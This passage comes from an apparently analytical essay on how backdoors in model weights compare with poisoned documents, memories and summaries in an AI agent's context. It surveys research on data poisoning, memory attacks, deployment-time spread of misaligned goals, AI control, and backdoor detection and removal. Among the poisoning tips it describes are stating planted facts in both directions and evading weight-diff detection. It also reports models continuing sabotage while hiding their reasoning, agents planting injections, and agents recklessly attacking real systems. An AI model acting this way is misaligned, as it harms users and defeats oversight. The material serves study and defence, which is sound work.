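| Harmful advice | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
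| Harmful advice | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe advice | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The effect therefore needs both harmful content and something that presents it as behaviour to continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following predicts this pattern, since a model asked to continue harmful advice will give more of it. That makes the 54.3% less surprising than it looks. The demonstrations are stronger evidence for a broad shift because they contain no explicit request to continue, although their layout implies one.

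Only some of the leading models in the study showed the effect. Grok 4.1 did, with a smaller gap of 10.9 percentage points for finance, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect when the examples stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it, and a group of open Qwen and Mistral models did not show it consistently, even with 128 examples. The susceptible models also differed from each other. When the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same style, Gemini followed bad answers equally well whether they appeared as its own earlier replies or as tool output. Grok followed them in 35.2% of responses to the finance set when they appeared as its own replies, but in fewer than 2% when they appeared as tool output. Susceptibility to planted behaviour therefore depends on how a model was trained to treat different parts of its context.

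For the purchasing assistant, the most relevant test used retrieval from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the prompt treated the retrieved texts as evidence, 1.0% of Gemini's answers to finance questions and 2.6% of its answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt asked Gemini to continue the texts' style, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. Even then, the finance test showed no clear spread to unrelated questions, where 4.5% of responses were misaligned, a rate not statistically significantly different from zero. A brochure that enters the context as a document may well change which supplier the assistant recommends, as Zou and colleagues' planted falsehoods changed answers to the questions they targeted. But these results give little reason to expect it to make the assistant worse at anything else.

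When Hu and colleagues planted a command in pretraining data, plain statements worked far better than sample conversations. When Liu and colleagues placed text in the context instead, sample conversations worked and documents did not. The two studies measured very different behaviours in models of very different sizes, and the effect of Hu and colleagues' conversations had to last through much later training. Still, an attacker who assumed that the same kind of text works best in both places would probably choose badly.

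### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

The best controlled comparison of the two routes deals with facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) invented sets of facts that no model could have seen. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set or put the set into its context, then tested whether the model could draw conclusions that followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

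One test required the model to name fictional celebrities from their descriptions. In the fine-tuning data, the name always came before the description. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, because it favoured other names that had appeared as answers in training. Earlier work had called this kind of failure in fine-tuned models the "reversal curse". With the whole dataset in its context, the same model was almost always right.

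The advantage of the context varied a good deal between tests:

- With nonsense comparisons, such as one invented animal being more dangerous than another, the context still did better on reversed questions, but by a smaller margin.
- On syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements, fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance and the context did much better than fine-tuning.
- In a larger body of linked facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning also managed some reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion. When the model had to deduce everything about a category from one fact, the context helped very little.

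Lampinen and colleagues could close the gap by having the model draw conclusions from the facts in its context, then adding those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often worked better than putting the original facts in the context. The conclusions contained no new information, but they stated what the model had failed to infer when the facts were only in its weights.

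This is direct evidence against a behavioural equivalence, since the same text led to different answers depending on whether the model read it or was fine-tuned on it. Suppose the planted sentence is that Ostrey supplies Marlow. A model that reads it can easily answer who supplies Marlow, while a model fine-tuned on it might only be able to answer whom Ostrey supplies. Someone poisoning the training data would therefore do well to state the fact in both directions. However, the study used only one model, which is now old, and mostly nonsense words. It also tested knowledge rather than behaviour that a trigger switches on. Lampinen and colleagues also cite researchers who think the two kinds of learning are more alike than they seem.

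Neither training nor reading generalises more broadly in every case. For facts, the fine-tuned model missed conclusions that the model with the context drew easily. For bad behaviour, the pattern looks closer to the reverse. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave well beyond programming, whereas bad examples in the context had no broad effect on several of the models Liu and colleagues tried. Differences in models and datasets may explain part of the contrast.

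### The comparison still missing

A limited search found no study that plants the same trigger and the same behaviour in both the training data and the context of one model. Yan and colleagues' comparison of two Alpaca models is close, but the training examples came from a stronger model. Two papers on classification tasks each describe one half of such an experiment. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning a backdoor into a model while keeping it close enough to the original to learn other tasks from examples in its context. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes planting a trigger in the context examples. The examples are all correctly labelled, but the attacker puts an unusual phrase around some of the negative ones, and the model then tends to label the user's text negative when the phrase accompanies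 it.

Existing results allow only a rough guess at how a matched pair of backdoors would differ. If Lampinen and colleagues' findings carry over from facts to triggers, the backdoor in the context should respond to paraphrases and indirect references to Marlow that the one in the weights misses. The adapter backdoor that learned a narrower rule than its makers expected fits this guess, but Hu and colleagues' trigger does not, since it worked just as well on file paths absent from the poisoned data.

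## How long planted behaviour lasts, how far it spreads and how it is removed

Poisoned context can keep affecting responses for as long as its source remains available. The system puts together a new context for every request, but the brochure in version B of the purchasing assistant stays in the company's files, and the retriever can select it again every day for years. The common view that changes to a model's weights are lasting and general, while poisoned context is temporary and local, is therefore true only for a single response. A fair comparison must consider how long the source of the behaviour lasts and how many requests it affects.

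### Surviving later training

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, and the command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived three further stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain such rare associations better. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other backdoors that stayed active after further fine-tuning on unrelated datasets. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, however, ordinary fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others.

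Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when later training plants a second backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to misuse its tools when it encountered a trigger, such as a city's name or a request in French. The misuse might be transferring money or deleting a file. They then trained the model to respond to another trigger with another action. Across 115 experiments, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In roughly a third of the remaining cases, the original backdoor survived intact. In the others, it was weaker or the old trigger set off the new action. The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities.

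Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights but leaves the brochure in the company's files, so a planted document can outlast several models.

### Surviving in memory and in summaries

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows planted memories from the session in which an agent saves them to the harm they cause later. One example resembles the purchasing assistant. An attacker hides a payment instruction in a supplier's PDF and marks it as valid until 30 June. The agent reviews the PDF in May and saves the payment details without the expiry date. In July it uses those details to pay an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account.

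The researchers ran 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The planted content was in memory after the first session in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it went on to cause the intended harm. But the later session started from a copy of the memory taken right after the first, so the 84.2% shows how easily such content gets into memory but is weak evidence of whether it would survive months of use.

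Wang and colleagues came closer to testing survival. Their planted entries still worked after 10 to 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated and discarded entries. Adding more records doesn't reliably weaken the attack either. In a different paper also titled *MemPoison* (2026), the corruption rate with 500 stored records was still 39% to 44% in the main tests, and about 21% when one system used another search method.

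Agents that work for hours also write summaries for themselves, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When the context is nearly full, the agent program has the model summarise the session and replaces the full record with the summary, a process developers call *compaction*. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads Ostrey's brochure early in a long session. The context initially shows that the line about Marlow comes from a supplier's brochure, but the summary may say only "Marlow orders: use Ostrey". The model then reads this in its own notes with no sign that it came from a supplier, and deleting the brochure no longer helps in that session.

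*Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines this loss of the source in coding agents. It also cites work on the opposite failure, in which compaction erases a safety rule the agent was supposed to follow. A summary could keep the supplier's claim and lose the company's rule about comparing three offers. There is less evidence on how often this happens than for memory stores. One earlier study that the paper reviews identified compaction as a route into memory. About half of the attacks in that study got their content saved, but the study didn't measure what the agents did afterwards.

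### How many people and tasks it reaches

A backdoor in the weights usually has more people within its reach than a document in one company's collection does, but the size of that audience is a poor guide to the number of affected answers. If a system answers $N$ requests a day, a share $f$ of them contains the trigger, and the planted behaviour appears in a share $r$ of those, the expected number of affected answers per day is

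$$N f r.$$

Suppose a backdoored model answers ten million requests a day, one in a million contains the trigger, and $r$ is 0.8. The backdoor then affects 8 answers a day. With the same $r$, a company's assistant that answers 1,000 requests a day, 5% of them about Marlow, would give 40 affected answers a day. These numbers are invented, but a real backdoor also stays hidden only if it leaves almost all users unaffected.

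A document can also spread further than a backdoor in the weights, which reaches only copies of the backdoored model and models derived from it. If Ostrey puts its brochure on the public web, the brochure can reach assistants built on models from many developers.

The common view has more support when "general" refers to the range of tasks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes models in which a backdoor planted with a single dataset carried over to more than ten tasks that were not in the poisoned data. The earlier results also fit this view, since fine-tuning on insecure code led to bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, while harmful documents in the context rarely did so on their own.

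### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

Planted text could spread much further if it led a model to write similar text for other models to read. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, describes how something similar could happen without an outside attacker. Developers run many copies, or instances, of a model at once. One instance might adopt an unwanted goal in an unusual situation that testing didn't cover, then leave a note about it in a memory that other instances read. Redwood Research argues that long-term goals are especially likely to spread this way, because an instance with such a goal has a reason to get others to share it.

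The essay names three routes: long-term memory, shared working material such as code and chat channels, and *online training*, in which the developer regularly trains the model on recent work. Online training would move the goal from the context into the weights. A second essay, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), adds the public internet and two kinds of tampering. An instance that escaped its controls inside an AI company might rewrite the instructions or memory files of other instances. It might also alter the servers that run them, for example by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. This would change neither the weights file nor the text of the context.

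The main real-world example in the second essay is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, which called itself MechaHitler for a period in July 2025. Redwood Research describes this as a character trait that spread through the internet during deployment. It gives no evidence favouring this explanation over others, such as a change in Grok's standing instructions. A crude persona that everyone can see is also very different from a hidden long-term goal.

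In 2025, Redwood Research called the risk of goals spreading during deployment "currently speculative" because it had seen no clear example and did not know which medium the goals would spread through. In 2026, it considered such spread the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. It still thought this "quite unlikely right now", because current models are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they do.

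Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, gives reasons to expect limited spread in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used internally and had released only to selected customers:

- Instances can reach each other mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, which software or employees monitor. Recent models are also poor at writing in codes that a monitor can't read.
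- If an unusual piece of text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably come across it.
- An early attempt would probably fail to spread far, or cause misbehaviour that is easy to detect.
- Spread over the open internet is less likely for a model that few people use.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to a single long session in which information passes from one context to the next through compaction. Most of these reasons concern whether people would notice the spread. They don't show that an instance that read such text would resist it. Redwood Research largely agreed with the analysis, but objected that Anthropic doesn't use it in its overall risk assessment. Redwood also expects that the model will soon no longer be weak at stealthy planning, a weakness on which the analysis partly relies.

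An incident in July 2026 makes the internet route look more plausible. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. Agents planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber safety filters and misconfigured some of the prompts, so agents may behave very differently in ordinary use. The material would spread misbehaviour only if another model found it and acted on it.

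### Continuing from a record of misconduct

*Misalignment continuation evaluations* test whether a model acts on such material by starting it partway through a record of misconduct and measuring whether it continues. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), researchers had a separate model generate records of an agent sabotaging safety research. They cut each record short and gave it to the tested model as its own task history, then checked whether the model reported and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

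Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing, and UK AISI doesn't know why. In 65% of the continuations where the record included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning differed from what it told the user, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

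None of the four models sabotaged research in the tests without such a record, so the context triggered the behaviour. The models' training also mattered, because their sabotage rates ranged from 0% to 7% in the same kind of test.

The record was artificial because none of the tested models had done the work in it. UK AISI acknowledges that models may never face this situation in practice, though one model could inherit another's unfinished task. All four models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, which may have changed their behaviour.

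*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that this behaviour helps attackers carry out undetected prompt injections. The test doesn't establish that, because it presented the sabotage as the model's own earlier work, whereas an injection arrives in an email or a web page. That difference mattered a great deal for Grok in the study by Liu and colleagues.

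### Finding and deleting

Deleting the planted document restores the system's earlier behaviour for every new query, if nothing else has changed. But the company has to find the document first, and a plain falsehood is hard to spot.

An agent's memory is harder to clean, because the planted content may be mixed with things the user wants to keep. In *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues gave the agents the same neutral clean-up request in every case, without identifying the planted content. The agents removed it and kept all the required legitimate memories in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41 percentage points. Someone who knew which entry to delete would presumably do better.

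Behaviour trained into a model's weights can't be removed by deleting a line of text. But if the original model is public, an investigator can compare it with the suspect version. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways of doing this. The most successful method subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones, finds the main directions in which the difference pushes the model's activations, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

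This method ranked a word that identified the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on a model with 4 billion weights. But the researchers already knew which word to look for, whereas an investigator would have to pick it out of many lists. An attacker can also evade the method by reordering the network's units or by training only certain layers. Methods that compare activations or outputs still work in those cases, but fail if the attacker trains the model to match the original on ordinary inputs. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. All of them assume the original model is clean, so they can't detect backdoors planted during its pretraining.

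Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger itself. One method ranked it first or second for some of the backdoors, but ranked it just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method was detecting text the model had learned from its training prompts, so a high rank did not prove there was a backdoor, and such searches need a control.

### Training a backdoor out

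A defender who can't find the trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) did this by planting a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then training the model to respond normally to that trigger. This can weaken the unknown backdoor if both triggers work through the same internal changes. The researchers compared the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, though some of this similarity may only reflect the similar answers that followed.

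The unknown backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Further training on refusals | Dummy backdoor, planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

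The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test backdoors designed to resist this defence.

Huang and colleagues used the same two steps on their tool-using agents, with a dummy action chosen independently of the attacker's. Planting the dummy erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it out removed almost all the rest. The defence worked here without knowledge of the attacker's goal, perhaps because every backdoor in the study led to an unwanted tool action, so they had more in common than insults and harmful advice do. Planting a dummy erased only about 36% of the backdoors in models that had two to four. In the example whose activations they examined, words related to the original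 trigger still showed up in the middle layers after the behaviour had gone. The researchers don't report whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that it is "currently unknown" how to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models. These two studies show that this is too pessimistic for small open models with backdoors from fine-tuning, but it may well still be true of leading models and backdoors from pretraining. It is also hard to check whether removal has worked. Iwahana, Huang and their colleagues could check because they had planted the original backdoors and knew the triggers. A real defender doesn't know the triggers, so a model may pass every test only because none of them included the right one. Anthropic also expects its pre-release tests to have particular difficulty catching backdoors from deliberate data poisoning.

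### What removal leaves behind

Deleting Ostrey's brochure doesn't cancel the orders the purchasing assistant has already placed. Removing planted behaviour also doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong account, or undo any harm a backdoor did before it was removed from the weights.

Copies can remain as well. The assistant may have saved the brochure's claim in its memory or passed it on in a summary. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that a malicious document could lead assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save a false memory about the user, which they could retrieve and use after the document was gone. According to *Compaction Laundering*, 60% to 89% of the attacks in that study ended in a harmful tool action or a data leak. If the company fine-tuned its model on the assistant's past recommendations, the preference for Ostrey may also be in the weights. Other people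 may also have downloaded a poisoned model, or built their own models on it, before anyone found the backdoor.

Removing the brochure also leaves the model as susceptible as before. The probability $\alpha$ that it would act on a similar document is unchanged, so another supplier can try the same thing the next day. To lower $\alpha$, the company has to change how the system presents documents to the model, or somebody has to train the model to treat them differently. Fully repairing version B may therefore involve changing the model's weights, even though nobody poisoned the model.

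## What counts as misalignment under existing definitions

If repairing version B can require new weights even though nobody poisoned the old ones, its model may have been misaligned before it received the brochure. Whether it was depends on the definition, because researchers call models, single actions, outputs and even pieces of input text "misaligned". Under several definitions, the answer also depends on whether the brochure contains an order or a false claim.

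### Causes in the training process

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists five ways in which a developer might accidentally train a misaligned model:

- *Direct misalignment:* the training data directly reward a specific misaligned behaviour, and the model shows the same behaviour in similar situations after release, without having to generalise much.
- *Emergent misalignment:* training after the pretraining stage rewards some misaligned behaviour, perhaps a fairly harmless one, which generalises to different and possibly more dangerous behaviour.
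- *Pretraining misalignment:* the model learns misaligned behaviour in pretraining, and later training doesn't suppress it enough. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models acting as agents have resorted to blackmail.
- *Proxy misalignment:* examples that each look harmless lead to bad behaviour when combined, as in the inductive backdoors of Betley and colleagues.
- *Deceptive alignment:* the model reasons in misaligned ways that nobody can detect and deliberately produces harmless-looking data.

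Anthropic's first example of direct misalignment is a backdoor inserted through data poisoning, which describes version A. The supplier planted the poisoned examples on purpose, so the result was an accident only for the developer. Under this definition, the result can still count as misalignment when a third party caused it with bad intent.

All five causes involve training. Ostrey's brochure was never in the training data, so planting it isn't one of them. Version B could qualify only if training left the model too ready to obey text in documents, a tendency that might count as pretraining or proxy misalignment. But then the model was misaligned before Ostrey wrote the brochure, and it is equally misaligned at every other company that uses it.

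Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also look for the cause in the system and its training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those arising from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems). In its short definition, misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

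Since it is unclear what a model "knows", they add a more exact definition. A system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, to find the reason, even if the model can't put it into words.

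*Extrinsic reasons* lie in the outside world. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that jokes about death without having been told the user is at a funeral. They class the joke as a mistake because it does harm due to a fact the system didn't have.

Version A is also misalignment under this definition, because Shah and colleagues name two kinds of intrinsic reason, incorrect training data and flawed reasoning or goals inside the model, and Version A involves the first. It counts whether the poison taught the assistant to favour Ostrey or to believe that Ostrey is the right choice, because Shah and colleagues' notion of knowing includes a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good.

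The false claim in version B looks more like a mistake. Knowing that the company never approved Ostrey would have prevented the bad recommendation, but that fact is missing from the context, just as the funeral was. Another of their examples of a mistake, in which an AI system takes a sarcastic text seriously and suggests putting glue on pizza, is even closer to this case. The answer changes if the context made clear that the claim came from the supplier, because the system then had grounds for doubt, and its failure to use them could be an intrinsic reason.

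The order is harder to classify. A probe could plausibly detect from the activations that the model is following an instruction in a document, which would make the reason intrinsic. But Shah and colleagues also write that misalignment has two sources: a flawed specification, such as wrong rewards or training data, and a goal that fits the training data but generalises badly. They argue that both are properties of the AI system and not of the setting in which people use it, and conclude that examining the model is sufficient to assess misalignment "for specific inputs". The choice of inputs matters here, because an examiner will see the clean model obey the order if the input includes Ostrey's brochure but will see nothing wrong if the input is only a question about lamps.

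### An attacker who is neither the user nor the AI

DeepMind's definition of misuse doesn't quite fit Ostrey either. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and "uses" includes asking, modifying and deploying. In version B, the user is an honest employee, and Ostrey has only written a brochure. In Shah and colleagues' summary, the user has bad intent in misuse and the AI has bad intent in misalignment, so neither description fits an outsider who harms the user through the AI.

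When Shah and colleagues define the four areas, they come close to describing such an attacker only where they compare misuse with "malicious use", an older term from a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. That term covers anyone who compromises an AI system to undermine someone else's security, which Ostrey arguably does in both versions. Version A could then be both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues allow for this, since they describe the areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

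*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had already distinguished the two kinds of attacker. A malicious user tries to make a model produce outputs "misaligned with the developer's principles", whereas a malicious third party feeds data to a system that an honest user is running. In both cases the developer has already trained the target model to be aligned, so a model can be aligned in one sense of the word and still give misaligned outputs under attack.

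### Misalignment that only some inputs bring out

Anthropic's risk report also classifies misalignment by how much of a model's behaviour it affects. In *coherent misalignment*, the assistant is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computations help cause most of its behaviour. In *context-dependent misalignment*, the assistant is better described as a collection of "sub-agents", at least one of them misaligned, that different inputs bring out. It may be entirely safe on inputs that don't bring out a misaligned sub-agent.

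Version A is a clear case of the context-dependent kind, because the preference for Ostrey appears only when somebody mentions Marlow. *Conditional misalignment*, the term Dubiński and colleagues use for the effects of their fish recipes and insecure code, means much the same thing.

Anthropic treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum and suggests a rough measure of coherence, which we can write as

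$$c(\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim X}\big[\,m_\theta(x)=1\,\big].$$

Here $X$ is the space of possible inputs, and $m_\theta(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ leads a model with weights $\theta$ to perform computations that Anthropic would consider misaligned. Nobody can calculate $m_\theta(x)$ today, because it would take a complete understanding of what the model computes (perfect interpretability). Anthropic notes in a footnote that even that might not settle whether a piece of reasoning is misaligned.

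The measure gives different results for planted documents depending on how we weight the inputs, which Anthropic doesn't specify. An input is everything in the context, including the brochure. If obeying the order in the brochure counts as misaligned, then the result for a model that obeys it depends on how much weight we give to inputs that contain the brochure.

If we weight all possible texts in some fixed way, planting the brochure doesn't change $c(\theta)$, because a context containing the brochure was always a possible input and its weight stays the same. If we instead weight each input by how often the company's assistant receives it, planting the brochure raises $c(\theta)$. For example, if 5% of requests mention Marlow and the assistant always obeys, $c(\theta)$ rises by 0.05, so the same model is more misaligned at this company than at one without the brochure. The poisoned training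 in version A raises $c(\theta)$ under either weighting because it changes $\theta$ itself.

Obeying the order may not count as misalignment. A model that mistakes Ostrey's order for the company's may contain nothing that should be called a misaligned sub-agent. However, Anthropic does accept some evidence of this kind. Its alignment findings include a result similar to UK AISI's. An early version of Mythos Preview was more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already present in a research record. Anthropic noted that the record was artificial but still considered the result relevant.

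The distinction between coherent and context-dependent misalignment matters to Anthropic because it expects the coherent kind to be more dangerous. A coherently misaligned model could take many small actions at different times that add up to something serious. A model with context-dependent misalignment could do this only if its first misaligned actions controlled what it read later, or if the same trigger were reliably present in many contexts. A document in a shared collection could supply such a trigger.

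The scope of the risk report also leaves open whether obeying the order counts as misalignment. The report covers actions that go against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, or that are otherwise plainly undesirable, even if the model did not intend the risk. It excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse. The assistant that believes a false claim has probably made an honest mistake. The assistant that obeys an order may have acted against its constitution, but this could also be misuse by Ostrey, if someone other than a user can commit misuse.

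### What the assistant is trying to do

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined *intent alignment* as a system trying to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for, which in the purchasing example is the company. This definition does not refer to training.

An assistant that believes the brochure's false claim is aligned but misinformed, because it is still trying to buy from the supplier the company wants. Whether an assistant that obeys the order is aligned depends on why it obeys. If it mistakes the order for one of the company's own instructions, it is still trying to serve the company. If it obeys whoever wrote the latest instruction, it is trying to do what Ostrey wants for that one answer.

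Version A divides in the same way. The poisoned training may have given the assistant something like an aim of favouring Ostrey, or something like a belief that the company has chosen Ostrey. Hu and colleagues suspected that their plain statements had produced something like a belief. An assistant with such a belief would be intent-aligned despite its poisoned weights. This definition therefore distinguishes false beliefs from foreign aims, and either can be in the weights or in the context. It is also unclear whether a simple learned association between two names counts as "trying".

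The recommendation looks the same in all these cases, so applying the definition requires evidence about what produced the recommendation. Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed four security incidents it had disclosed in 2026. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of a simulation.

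After a fuller investigation, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. *Biased reasoning* is reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

Part of the evidence came from *resampling*, in which researchers edit what a model has seen and restart it from some point in the record. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept acting much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

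Anthropic counted both models' behaviour as misaligned, although it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Behaviour can therefore count as misaligned under Anthropic's definition even if the context contains a false statement or the test setting is very specific. The incidents are not examples of version B, because nobody planted the false statement to steer the models.

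The same kind of test would be useful for the purchasing assistant, however. The company could run the request again with a note that the claim about Marlow comes from Ostrey. If the recommendation changes, the brochure had misled the assistant. If it stays the same, the assistant is disregarding evidence, which is closer to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Asking the assistant for its reasons would be less reliable. Anthropic now thinks its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude wrote.

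### Judging one action at a time

Some researchers avoid the question of what a model wants by applying the word to single actions. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, study agents that operate a computer for a user. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent takes the action in service of the user's instruction, not in response to other directives, such as instructions injected into a web page.
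2. The action has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. One can reasonably interpret the action as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An action that fails any of these conditions is misaligned. Following the order in Ostrey's brochure fails the first, so it is misaligned even if the model's weights are clean, and whether or not the model knew the order came from an outsider.

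The recommendation in version A fails the second condition because the company doesn't want a bad deal. But it fits poorly into Ning and colleagues' categories of misaligned actions. One category covers agents that follow malicious instructions in their environment, and another covers harm that comes from an agent's own limitations rather than an attack. Version A involved an attack, but it happened during training, and its effect is now inside the model.

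Ning and colleagues' text supports classifying the false-claim case as either aligned or misaligned. The purchase has an undesired consequence, which would make the action misaligned. But they also write that an unsuccessful action can be aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, and the assistant that trusts the brochure is making such an attempt.

People can apply the definition fairly consistently, at least to clear cases. Three annotators labelled actions from 558 recorded tasks, and their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions in the final set, 562 followed malicious instructions. That share doesn't show how common such actions are in practice, because the researchers deliberately included records of successful attacks.

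*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise uses terms that describe what an agent does, such as leaking information, deceiving the user or secretly sabotaging a task. It labels each scenario with the term whose published definition fits the agent's action. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) combine both usages. They call misconduct caused by a poisoned memory "induced misalignment" but insist that the model itself is not misaligned.

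*AlignSentinel* (2026) calls an input misaligned if it contains an instruction that conflicts with one of higher priority, and aligned if its instruction is consistent with the higher-priority one. Inputs without instructions form a third class. The order in Ostrey's brochure would be a misaligned input if it conflicted with the company's own rules, while the false claim would fall into the third class.

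### How security specialists sort the same cases

Security specialists usually start from what the attacker did. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Version A and version B differ in stage, since A is an attack during training and B is an attack during use. Both fall under the same category of goal, *integrity violations*, in which the attacker makes a system fail at its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives.

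Their treatment of version B is broader than the usual meaning of indirect prompt injection. They list poisoning a document collection as one of its techniques, citing *PoisonedRAG*'s planted falsehoods as an example, so both kinds of brochure belong in the same category. They also state that the attacker in such cases is a third party and that the user is often the victim. They therefore have a clear category for Ostrey, while DeepMind's four areas do not.

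NIST's index uses the label "Misaligned Outputs" for integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection and has a separate label for backdoor poisoning. Someone who looked up "misaligned" in the index would therefore find version B and not version A, the opposite of what Anthropic's list of sources would suggest. But the label describes the outputs rather than the model, and the taxonomy covers only attacks, so a model that went wrong without an attacker would be outside its scope.

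A computer security course at Berkeley draws the line differently again. In CS161's *Discussion 14* (2026), students choose the best of four categories for each scenario:

- attacks on the model itself, in which an attacker changes what it learns or how it behaves
- attacks on the surrounding AI system, including its retrieval database
- attacks using AI, in which a person uses it as a tool for some other harmful goal
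- attacks by AI, or misalignment, in which the deployed model itself acts against the goals of its developer or operator

In one scenario, which is almost exactly version A, a supplier slips a few poisoned examples with a trigger into the training data. The expected answer is that this is an attack on the model itself. Version B would be an attack on the surrounding system, because the retrieval database is part of that system, although an instruction written to manipulate the model could also count as an attack on the model. In the course's own example of misalignment, which explicitly rules out an outside attacker, a model behaves well in testing and then disables monitoring after release.

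Anthropic and CS161 therefore disagree about version A, in which the weights have changed. Anthropic classifies a poisoned backdoor as direct misalignment, while the course classifies it as an attack. Part of the difference comes from the course exercise, which asks for one best category per scenario, so choosing "attack on the model" doesn't necessarily imply that the resulting model is aligned.

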